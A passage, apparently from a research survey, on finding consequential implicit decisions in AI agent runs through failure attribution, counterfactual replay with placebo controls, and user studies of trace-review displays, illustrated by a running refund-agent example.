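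Another way to test the labels is to have several people label the same runs and keep their disagreements. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%.

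This overstates the disagreement about the *most* important step, since the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked for one decisive step per TraceElephant failure, and the first independent answers had a moderate agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fair number of the labels still depended on later discussion.

In and colleagues also argue that models are better at the task than single labels suggest. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with the experts' ranking. A perfect ranking would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by hand-built teams and 0.79 on runs by algorithm-built teams, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. These scores are not comparable with step accuracy, so they don't show how much of the earlier weakness came from the labels.

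The experts' reasons for disagreeing can help identify implicit decisions. In one example, an expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. If the task didn't specify a method, the agents made an implicit decision when they chose one. An analyst could therefore look for steps that one expert marks as a mistake and another accepts. A benchmark with one agreed label would hide these disagreements.

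### More detail and more false alarms

The TraceElephant results suggest giving a reviewer as much of the trace as possible, but some kinds of detail can make a model reject good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good food. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the other half each violated one requirement. The evidence always included a customer review that revealed the violation.

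The study varied what reviewers were told about how the assistant had reached its recommendation. Some saw no account, and others saw accounts ranging from a four-step summary to an eight-step one that included a claim that a requirement had been double-checked. These accounts came from templates, so they added claims but, unlike a log of tool calls, no evidence.

Across 4,551 judgments, the models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the account contained. But some models rejected more of the good recommendations when the account was longer.

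| Reviewer | Good recommendations rejected with no account | With the longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 (range) | 22–26% | 30–37% |

The increase for the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models could distinguish good from bad recommendations about as well as before, but they had become more likely to reject both.

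About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Labeling each piece with the restaurant's name eliminated this complaint and reduced the false alarms. Even with labels, Qwen's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account grew longer. Some reviewers seemed to count a requirement as violated whenever the evidence did not confirm it.

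Recording which document each percentage in a refund trace came from should therefore help a reviewer more than a paragraph in which the agent claims to have checked every policy. The shop could also test a model reviewer on refunds it already considers acceptable. A model that flags nearly all of them would do little to show which choices a person should check, even if it never missed a bad one.

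### Choices in runs that passed

In failure attribution, the model already knows that something went wrong, and often knows the correct answer as well. *CoLFA* (2026), for instance, includes the task's expected answer in its attribution system's prompt. On TraceElephant, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the model did not have this answer. For most runs, a shop that reviews its refunds knows neither whether something went wrong nor what the correct amount was, since all four possible amounts pass its automatic check.

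Benchmarks also tend to leave out runs in which a questionable choice did no visible harm. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) injects errors into agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Its measure of attribution accuracy excludes runs that recovered, because they have no failure to attribute. This makes sense for debugging, but an analyst looking for consequential choices would also want to find those that raised the probability of a bad outcome even though the run turned out well.

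A defensible choice also has no obvious correction. Both of the shop's policies are in force, so a model looking for mistakes might reasonably skip the step where the agent opened one of them. A method that has to name one step in every run will name one even in a run without mistakes, and its accuracy on failures does not show whether that step is worth reviewing. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how well models find implicit decisions in successful runs.

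A failure can still show reviewers what to look for in other runs. In the shop's log, the agent relied on "Delivery Terms" alone in 62 of 100 refunds. If one of those customers complains and a reviewer traces the refund amount to that document, the shop can search the log for the other 61 refunds.

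## How does replaying a run test whether a choice mattered?

A split in a flowchart, a cluster with many failures or an entry on a model's list shows where a choice may have mattered. Counterfactual replay tests whether it did by changing the choice and letting the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds more or less often, the choice mattered.

### Replaying one choice

Suppose again that the right refund on order 4417 was 13 euros, and that the shop wants to know whether the agent's choice to open "Delivery Terms" mattered. The analyst repeats lines 1 to 5 of the run in a test copy of the shop's system, where no money moves. This gives the agent the same instruction, order record and search results as before. The analyst then enters a call that opens "Customer Promise" instead, as if the agent had made it. The agent sees the document and continues on its own. Because runs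 can diverge by chance within a few words, one continuation proves little, so the analyst repeats the procedure several times and counts the correct refunds.

That count can still be misleading, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) tested this on web tasks that teams of agents had failed. Rerunning the whole task with no guidance repaired 6.9% of the failures, while feedback from a critic repaired 3.7%. In one rerun, the team gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general historical patterns rather than the evidence the task required.

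A placebo replay measures how much of the success comes from restarting. The analyst restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue as before. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on the difference between the two success rates. Suppose the agent continues $k$ times after the replacement and $k$ times after the placebo, and that $c_{\text{new}}$ and $c_{\text{placebo}}$ of these continuations succeed. The effect of the replacement is then

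$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{k} - \frac{c_{\text{placebo}}}{k}$$

The formula estimates the difference between the two probabilities in the definition of a consequential choice, using $k = 5$ continuations for each term.

One of their examples resembles the refund run. An agent in a simulated online shop had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries. It failed because the email it sent the customer, at step 43 of 44, was incomplete. Thirteen models each read the run and proposed a replacement for one action.

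| Replacement | Models | Successes after it | Successes after the placebo | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

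The last model changed a refund that had apparently been correct, which made things worse.

After the placebo at step 42, the agent had to write the email again, and three of five continuations succeeded. After the placebo at step 43, the incomplete email had already gone out, and only one of five succeeded. This suggests that the agent often gets the email right and was partly unlucky in this run, but five continuations are too few to be sure. Even a gap as large as 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 would come up by chance about 5% of the time if the email made no difference.

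### Thirteen models and 62 failures

To collect failures, Canale and Soulis had small, cheap models make 792 first attempts at tasks in their simulated shop. Many tasks contained traps like those in the refund example, such as an outdated policy or an earlier refund to deduct. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, and if restarting at its first irreversible action succeeded at most one time in five. This left 62 repeatable failures, averaging 66 steps.

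The 13 models were told that each run had failed but not why. They could not pass advice to the agent, because the program discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement action.

Grok 4.7 had the largest average effect, +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest, +32.3. The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and at the highest setting Haiku scored +47.4. There were five failures that no model repaired.

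Restarting alone led to success 27.7% of the time when Canale and Soulis restored runs at random steps and repeated the original action. They say that correcting for this placebo removes that much recovery from every score, but in their table the correction lowers the models' success rates by only 2 to 12 points. The corrections are probably smaller because the models mostly chose late steps, where a restart leaves less to redo.

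Replay methods without a placebo can identify almost any step as a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If restarting from a step succeeds 27.7% of the time on its own, five corrections that change nothing important would still produce at least one success in 80% of cases.

Canale and Soulis also checked whether agreement about the step predicts a successful repair. For each failure, they compared a model's chosen step with the one that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most, on 87% of failures, but came eighth in repairing them. Across the 13 models, rankings by agreement and by repair correlated at only 0.43. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that score agreement with a label, but some of the mismatch is noise, since repair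 rankings from two random halves of the failures correlated at only 0.47 with each other. For individual answers, agreement did predict better repairs. Repairs at the most popular step had an average effect of +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 at other steps.

Always choosing the last step beat every method on some τ-bench failures, but it did poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 when it had to replace the last action and +45.2 when it could choose which action to replace.

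The results also suggest that replay can test whether an omission mattered. Replacement actions that made the agent read a document, page or order it had skipped had an average effect of +41.1 points, compared with +46.5 for redoing the faulty action directly, although the two groups cover different failures. In 17 of the 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent had never opened an image attachment. These failures were easier to repair than the other 16 because making the agent look at the image was often enough. In each case, however, a model first had to notice what was missing.

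### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In a second experiment, a model monitored each run as it unfolded. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run. The runs included 62 failures and 25 successes, and the model was not told which were which, so its position was closer to that of someone reviewing ordinary runs.

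GPT-6.1 Sol was much worse at this than at explaining failures afterwards. On the same 62 failing runs, its effect was +30.6 points, compared with +45.2 for explaining afterwards, a gap of 14.5 points before rounding. The three other models that did both tasks each had a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it seems to have lost points because of when and how it intervened. In 40% of these runs, it intervened before the step it named in its later diagnosis. In 81%, it made the agent read something rather than redo the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other models. An agent can read the right document early and still make the same mistake later.

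### What it costs to test every step

Five continuations per replay are enough for comparing models, because the chance errors average out over 62 failures. Testing a particular step takes far more. To distinguish two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, one needs about

$$n = \frac{(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

continuations in each arm, meaning after the replacement and after the placebo. At the 5% significance level and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the first factor is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or about 7.85. Telling a success rate of 40% from one of 60% therefore takes $7.85 \times 0.48 / 0.04$, or about 94 continuations per arm. Testing one alternative at each of 60 steps takes $2 \times 94 \times 60$, or about 11,300. For comparison, Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations in their whole study.

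Even then, about three of the 60 steps would look consequential by chance if none were. A simple correction raises the total to about 25,000 continuations. Rare harms also take many continuations to detect. If a choice doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 5% to 10%, detecting the increase takes about 430 continuations per arm.

*Before the Fall* describes a useful first check. The check compares how often an agent fails from a given point in a run with how often it fails from the start of the task. If the two rates are the same, the steps up to that point did not make failure more likely, and there is little reason to test each of them. The paper reports tests on 120 tasks that include refunds and orders.

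*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to search for consequential steps without inventing alternatives. The program restores the run to just before a step and lets the same agent choose that step and everything after it again. A free restart before step 8 is the same as a placebo replay of step 7, since both begin right after the original step 7. An analyst can therefore run about 94 continuations from each of the 60 states, some 5,600 in total, and look for the points where the success rate falls.

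When the agent chooses an early step again, it also chooses every later step again. In the refund run, restarting before the order lookup would sometimes lead the agent to open the other policy, so the lookup would seem to matter even if the lookup itself made no difference. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls this step the "point of commitment". Running more continuations may move this point later, because a larger sample can reveal a small effect at a later step.

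Restarts of this kind also test only what the agent might plausibly do. If it opens "Delivery Terms" every time, the success rate will not change at that step, and only forcing it to do something else can show whether that choice matters.

### Choosing which steps to replay

Most work on making replay more efficient comes from training, where researchers use replays to work out which of an agent's actions to reinforce. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested at most four steps in each run of a coding agent, with one alternative per step. They preferred steps where the model was uncertain and steps that changed something, such as file edits.

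The agent trained with replay solved 41.7% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair problems, compared with 36.4% after training that used only the final outcome. Replay increased the computing time from 188 to 321 hours on an H100 chip, but giving outcome-only training about the same amount of time raised its score only to 36.7%.

Selecting steps this way works for training but would be risky for recovering implicit decisions, because it skips any step where the model is nearly certain of its action. If the model had a firm habit of opening "Delivery Terms", that step would be skipped.

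Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, studied agents that answer questions by searching, reading and checking passages. A small model first predicts how much each decision contributed to the result. The program then replays a random subset of the decisions, running the agent's action and one alternative once each, and uses these replays to correct the predictions. If $d$ is the predicted contribution, $q$ the probability of replaying the decision, and $D$ the difference in the final score, the estimate is

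$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the program replays the decision and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the program replays one in four such decisions, and each replay gives a difference of 1. The estimate is 0.2 for a decision without a replay and $0.2 + 4 \times 0.8 = 3.4$ for one with a replay. These average to the correct value of 1, because three quarters of the decisions get 0.2 and one quarter get 3.4. The method gives good averages over many decisions, but it shouldn't be used to judge one refund, because no single decision can contribute 3.4 to a score between 0 and 1.

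Meng and colleagues tested the estimates in a small artificial environment where they could calculate the true contributions. The corrections reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. Choosing decisions for replay with equal probability did slightly better, with an error of 0.065. The selective method directs replays to the decisions that most affect training, which aren't necessarily the ones an analyst would want to measure. For the shop, a simple random sample may be just as good.

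In training, the method raised the share of questions with both a correct answer and complete evidence by 4.19 percentage points on one dataset and 3.86 on another, compared with a method that had the same access to replays but used them without this correction. The advantage was too small to detect after a single update but grew over many updates. At the largest computing budget that Meng and colleagues compared on the second dataset, uniform replay did better. The gain nearly disappeared when they corrupted 20% of the labels from the step that checks claims against passages.

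### Deleting a document

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) changed what an agent had read rather than what it had done. Their agent, a small Qwen model, answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times per question. They deleted the documents it read from the search results, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search each time. They combined the resulting changes in the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns into one score.

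One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage with the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model given only this passage can't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such passages "bridge" documents.

Across 23,322 deletions, the effect of removing a document had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much it helped a model that read only that document. The study counted 35.7% of the documents as bridges, which looked useless alone but made the run worse when deleted.

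The Hawaii example is convincing, but the 35.7% figure is much less so. The experiment had no placebo, so a document could count as a bridge because the rerun happened to go slightly worse. The median deletion had no effect, and on average the answers got slightly better. If many of the changes were due to chance, the correlation would also be close to zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that 35.6% of documents would count as bridges if the two measures were unrelated, so they don't treat the 35.7% as a separate finding. Rerunning each search several times with the document in place would show how much of the effect is real.

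The shop could delete the 5-euro credit from the order record in the same way. If the agent still pays 12 euros about as often as it does with the credit in the record, the credit probably has little influence on the amount.

### Removing a step

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one step at a time from successful runs and replays the remaining recorded actions, skipping any later action that the removal made impossible. If the task still succeeds, it labels the step redundant. The model does not run again, so this test takes much less compute than letting an agent continue.

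In one run, an agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It went to two drawers and opened them, found the knife on a countertop, washed it and took it to the table. The test labeled the four drawer steps redundant and the other six necessary. Wen and colleagues used such labels to train small agents, which then completed 92.2% of household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 86.7% for the best other training method.

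However, "redundant" here only means that the task can be done without the step. The agent opened the drawers because it did not know where the knife was. The remaining actions go straight to the countertop because the agent had already found the knife there in the original run. An agent that skipped the drawers would still have had to search somewhere.

For the same reason, the test can't judge steps that only gather information. In the refund run, removing the step that opened "Delivery Terms" would change nothing, because the next recorded action pays 12 euros regardless. Wen and colleagues therefore label all such steps necessary by default. But an analyst looking for implicit decisions would want to test these steps, which requires letting the agent react to the change.

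A failed replay doesn't prove that a step was necessary either. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that opens a cabinet, walks into the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Removing only the return makes the task fail, but the agent could have skipped both the walk to the bathroom and the return.

### When one correction is not enough

The refund of 12 euros contains two mistakes if 13 is the right amount: the agent followed the wrong policy and ignored the credit.

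| Correction | Refund | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 euros | No |
| Follow "Customer Promise" | 18 euros | No |
| Deduct the 5 euros | 7 euros | No |
| Both | 13 euros | Yes |

Either mistake is enough to make the refund wrong. Correcting only the policy or only the deduction therefore has no effect on success if the agent still makes the other mistake. An analyst who tested the two corrections separately could conclude that neither mistake mattered.

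The ReplayRCA results fit this problem. In the 13 failures where the automatic check found three or more kinds of error, a single replacement had an average effect of only +13.4 points. In 12 failures with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, the average effect was +73.5 points, perhaps because one correction often led the agent to issue the refund and send a complete email.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide credit among interacting steps, as Balaji and colleagues did for forks. The program keeps some of the recorded steps, lets the agent choose the others again, and measures how often the run fails. It repeats this with different sets of kept steps. A step's credit is how much keeping it raises the failure rate, averaged over all the orders in which the steps could be added to the kept set.

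Suppose that when the agent chooses again, it follows the right policy half the time and deducts the credit half the time. It then gets both right in a quarter of runs.

| Recorded choices kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 75% |
| Policy only | 100% |
| Treatment of the credit only | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

Keeping the recorded policy choice raises the failure rate by 25 points if the agent is free to reconsider the credit, and by 0 points if the credit choice is already held fixed, for an average of 12.5 points. The credit choice also averages 12.5 points, and together they account for the full difference between 75% and 100%. This method attributes part of the increase to each mistake, whereas testing them one at a time attributed none to either.

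Shah's test covers the opposite case, in which a simulated run fails only if two steps *both* go wrong. Correcting either step would usually prevent the failure, so testing them separately would assign most of the responsibility to each and count it twice. The Shapley method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about 0 to a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works on a known process, but Shah has not validated it on failures of real agents.

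The method also works only if the agent sometimes gets everything right when it chooses again. If the refund agent never deducted the credit, all four failure rates would be 100% and both choices would get zero credit for the failure. The shop would then have to force both corrections at once. Testing every combination of two choices takes four sets of replays, but for ten choices it takes 1,024.

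### A repair at a different step

A repair can succeed without identifying the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and so pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 might repair the run, and so might entering the right amount at step 40. Both repairs count under their score, which is reasonable if the only goal is for the run to succeed.

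A replacement can even repair a run at a step where the agent did nothing wrong. In the refund example, the analyst could replace the final message with a second refund of one euro, which would bring the total to 13. The replay would show a large effect at line 11, although both mistakes came earlier.

To find the decision behind a failure, an analyst therefore has to consider only alternatives that settle the same question. Opening "Customer Promise" instead of "Delivery Terms" is such an alternative, whereas the extra euro only compensates for the result.

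### What replay needs

Replay requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, but a saved copy may be less complete than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but their behavior differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

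The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. Saving this position removed all the differences. The final score was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A fixed program chose the actions in this test, so it is unclear how much such differences would affect a model.

Comparing a replacement with a placebo from the same faulty copy is still fair because the fault affects both, but the result may not apply to the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often restored runs match the original when nothing has changed. ReplayRCA includes a similar check. Before making the replacement, the program repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result is identical.

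Real payments and emails can't be undone, so the shop would need a realistic copy of its system to replay a run. Testing some omissions also requires inventing a response. To test whether the agent should have asked which policy applies, someone has to write the supervisor's answer, and the effect of asking depends on that answer.

The measured effect of a choice also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Opening "Delivery Terms" would look like a good choice compared with opening an unrelated document, and perhaps a bad one compared with opening "Customer Promise". Meng and colleagues generate the alternative without looking at the agent's own action, because an alternative picked in response to that action can make a bad decision look good. For the shop, the documents marked "in force" are an obvious source of alternatives, including ones the agent never opens.

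Finally, someone has to decide which outcome to measure. The shop's automatic check accepts any refund. If the outcome is passing that check, every continuation in which the agent pays something counts as a success, and replay will show no effect of the policy or the credit. If the shop recorded the amount instead, replay would show that opening "Customer Promise" raises the refund from 12 to 18 euros when the agent still ignores the credit, even if nobody has decided which amount is right.

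## Do recovered decisions help people review an agent's work?

Replay can show that the choice of document changed a refund, but someone at the shop still has to judge whether the agent chose well. That person may have only a few minutes to review a long list of choices. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested ForkSCOPE's viewer with users. Other researchers have tested similar displays, often with material prepared by hand. These displays can help people understand a run, but there is little evidence that they help people notice more errors on their own.

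### Listing the agent's assumptions

People easily overlook assumptions in an ordinary trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first had 12 people use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and two participants noticed that.

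The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots and passages of the trace. Another 12 people each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They each saw four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
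| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after catching one (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The second row follows from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.) People found errors faster with the new display, but the time saving is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero. They did not find errors more often. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

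The increase in confidence is more worrying. With the new display, people who missed an error were, on average, more confident than people who caught one. The display may have caused this by marking each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. The researchers assigned these marks by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. For the refund, a check mark next to "compensation policy found" would be accurate and would probably reassure a reviewer, but it would be less useful than "Assumed that Delivery Terms applies, although Customer Promise is also in force."

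All the participants worked at one large technology company. They could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the display.

### Confident reviewers

People can also be confident and wrong when they check code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

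The time people spent was a better sign of whether they had found the flaw. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they found it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it.

Their alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. This suggests someone who has just approved fifty good refunds may not look closely at the next one. The shop could mix in a few refunds with known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, which would be more informative than asking reviewers how sure they feel.

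### Showing the paths not taken

Even a good list of assumptions can leave the reader to work out what else the agent might have done. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows the alternatives and their results. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics but were not experts, considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. They saw a single analysis for one question. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses, with a grid of the choices behind each result.

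All the analyses were defensible, but the single one always had the lowest or highest of the nine results. Participants gave their best guess before and after seeing the results. The researchers measured how far an extreme result had pulled them:

$$W = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{initial guess}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial guess}}$$

The weight a person gives a result ranges from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. The average weight on an extreme result was 0.28 lower when participants saw several analyses. Their final guesses were also closer to the median of the nine results, though this effect was less certain. They spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and reported more mental effort. Nine analyses brought little benefit over three, so a reviewer may need only a few well-chosen alternatives.

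People rarely thought of alternatives themselves. Only six of the 48 named a specific variable to adjust for or a specific model when asked what they would try next. This is a good reason to recover decisions, because a reviewer who sees only a 12-euro refund based on "Delivery Terms" may never wonder whether there is another policy. The table of four possible refunds in the first section is a small path map of this kind.

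However, the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. Participants saw more extreme results than most single runs would give, so a typical run would mislead people less. There was also no correct answer, so a guess near the median was not necessarily more accurate. Human experts supplied the alternatives, whereas a list recovered from traces could include silly options or leave out important ones. Nobody has tested how reviewers would cope with that.

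### From a claim back to its evidence

Once reviewers know about a choice, they need to find the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that links an agent's claims to the steps and files behind them. The tool copies the session's transcript unchanged and splits it into records. A model then groups the records into small units of work, such as a command and its output, and the units into phases such as planning, inspecting and validating. Files, tables and plots get their own nodes. The model also adds links such as "uses", "produces" and "supports", so a reviewer can work backwards from the final claim.

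Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions of the coding agent Codex, one in which it analyzed air-quality data and one in which it added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. In the second session, LEDGER's graph showed that the agent had written most of the function first and added the handling of missing nodes only after its tests had passed. A reviewer would not have known this from the finished code alone. The graph also showed which test covered which part of the function.

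These are demonstrations, and the paper includes no test with reviewers. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how often the links are right or whether a second attempt would produce the same graph. They warn that the model's groups and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible.

Two user studies of related tools offer some evidence. In one, *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers reviewed cases in three formats. They scored 18 out of 20 with loose fragments of the sources and 20 out of 20 with a cross-linked ledger. The third format added paths through the evidence, but it could not improve on a perfect score, so it would take harder cases to tell whether a graph helps.

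*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. It compared a visual trace with a coding agent's ordinary terminal log, using ten traces from real sessions. The visual trace helped people answer multiple-choice questions about what had happened and where the error was, and do so faster. But people who are asked about an error know there is one to find, while someone reviewing ordinary runs has to notice it first.

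A reviewer who works backwards from a claim could also miss an implicit decision. In the refund run, the reviewer would follow sound links from the final message to the payment of 12 euros, and from there to the 10% in "Delivery Terms". "Customer Promise" appears only in the search results and no step relies on it, so the reviewer might never see it and could conclude that the refund was well justified.

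Part of this problem is that traces lack some of the information reviewers want. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven things that code reviewers want to know with what a trace contains. It concludes that a trace fully answers only one, which is what agent, model and prompt produced the change. A trace only partly answers the question about alternative solutions, because discarded edits show only the solutions that the agent tried. Estes and colleagues plan to test summaries of this evidence with reviewers but have not yet done so.

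### Asking during the work

An agent can ask about choices before it acts, rather than leaving them to be reconstructed later. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents Aporia, a coding assistant that does this. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the planned feature, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' identities from authors. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. It writes the code once the programmer is satisfied.

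Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on a task with Aporia and 25 minutes on one with Claude Code, both running the same model. They then described the rules their program enforced, without looking at the code. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant, for example, believed that outsiders could see nothing of a submitted paper, although the program let them open the PDF.

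Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. The closest thing in the study to implicit decisions were rules that the code enforced but the participant didn't mention, such as listing reviewers alphabetically. There were 1.71 of these per program with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, a difference that could be due to chance. Aporia gave people fewer false beliefs about their programs, but the study doesn't establish that it left fewer choices unnoticed.

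People may also answer the questions without thinking about them. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some. Kasibatla and colleagues note that the assistant may not ask the question that matters.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an agent that pauses after each important step. The 16 participants found an average of 2.12 issues per session, compared with 1.75 when the agent did everything at once, and they could explain its work in more detail. But the results were hardly better, meeting 53% of the requirements instead of 50%. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. Their study gives stronger evidence that this helps people understand the work than that it improves the work.

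Interrupting a run to ask a person can prevent a wrong payment, but it takes someone's time in every run, including the many in which the agent would have chosen well. It also requires the agent to recognize that there is a question. An agent that opens the first search result and never looks at the second won't ask which one to use. Reconstructing decisions afterward lets the agent finish, and comparing many runs can reveal questions nobody anticipated, but it can't prevent a wrong payment the agent has already made.

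The shop could combine the two by using past traces to discover that the agent switches between two policies, asking a supervisor once which one applies, and writing the answer into the system prompt. Answering the same question for each of ten thousand refunds, at a minute each, would take the supervisor about 167 hours. Interruptions make more sense for choices that no general rule can settle, especially before an action that is hard to undo.

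### Which choices to review

Nobody can review every choice, so the shop needs a way to choose which ones to review. Ullrich and colleagues at the research institute Fraunhofer IESE propose five criteria for this, mentioned in the first section: impact, scope, uncertainty, reversibility and validation effort. One could apply them to the three choices in the refund run as follows.

| Criterion | Following "Delivery Terms" | Ignoring the 5 euros | Not asking the supervisor |
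|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6 euros, and perhaps a broken promise | 5 euros | None directly, but an answer could have changed both other choices |
| Scope | All late orders | Late orders with an earlier credit | All late orders while both policies are in force |
| Uncertainty (of the evidence) | High: two policies conflict | High: the record gives no reason for the credit | High: the agent had seen two policies in force |
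| Reversibility | Easy to pay more later | Hard to get an overpayment back | The shop can still ask, but only after paying |
| Validation effort (to check the choice) | One ruling on which policy applies | Looking up the reason for each credit | Little to see that the agent didn't ask, more to learn what the answer would have been |

The three choices are similarly uncertain, which may be common with implicit decisions, since the specification leaves all of them open. The first two also have a similar impact per order, but they differ in scope. Suppose the shop has ten thousand late orders a year, averaging 120 euros, and the agent relies on "Delivery Terms" alone in 62% of them, as in the earlier log. If "Customer Promise" should have applied, the shop underpays its customers by 37,200 euros a year. If one order in ten has an earlier credit that the agent wrongly ignores, the shop overpays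 by 5,000 euros. One ruling would settle which document applies, while the credits might take a thousand separate checks. It therefore makes sense to ask the supervisor about the choice of document first, which also deals with most of the omission.

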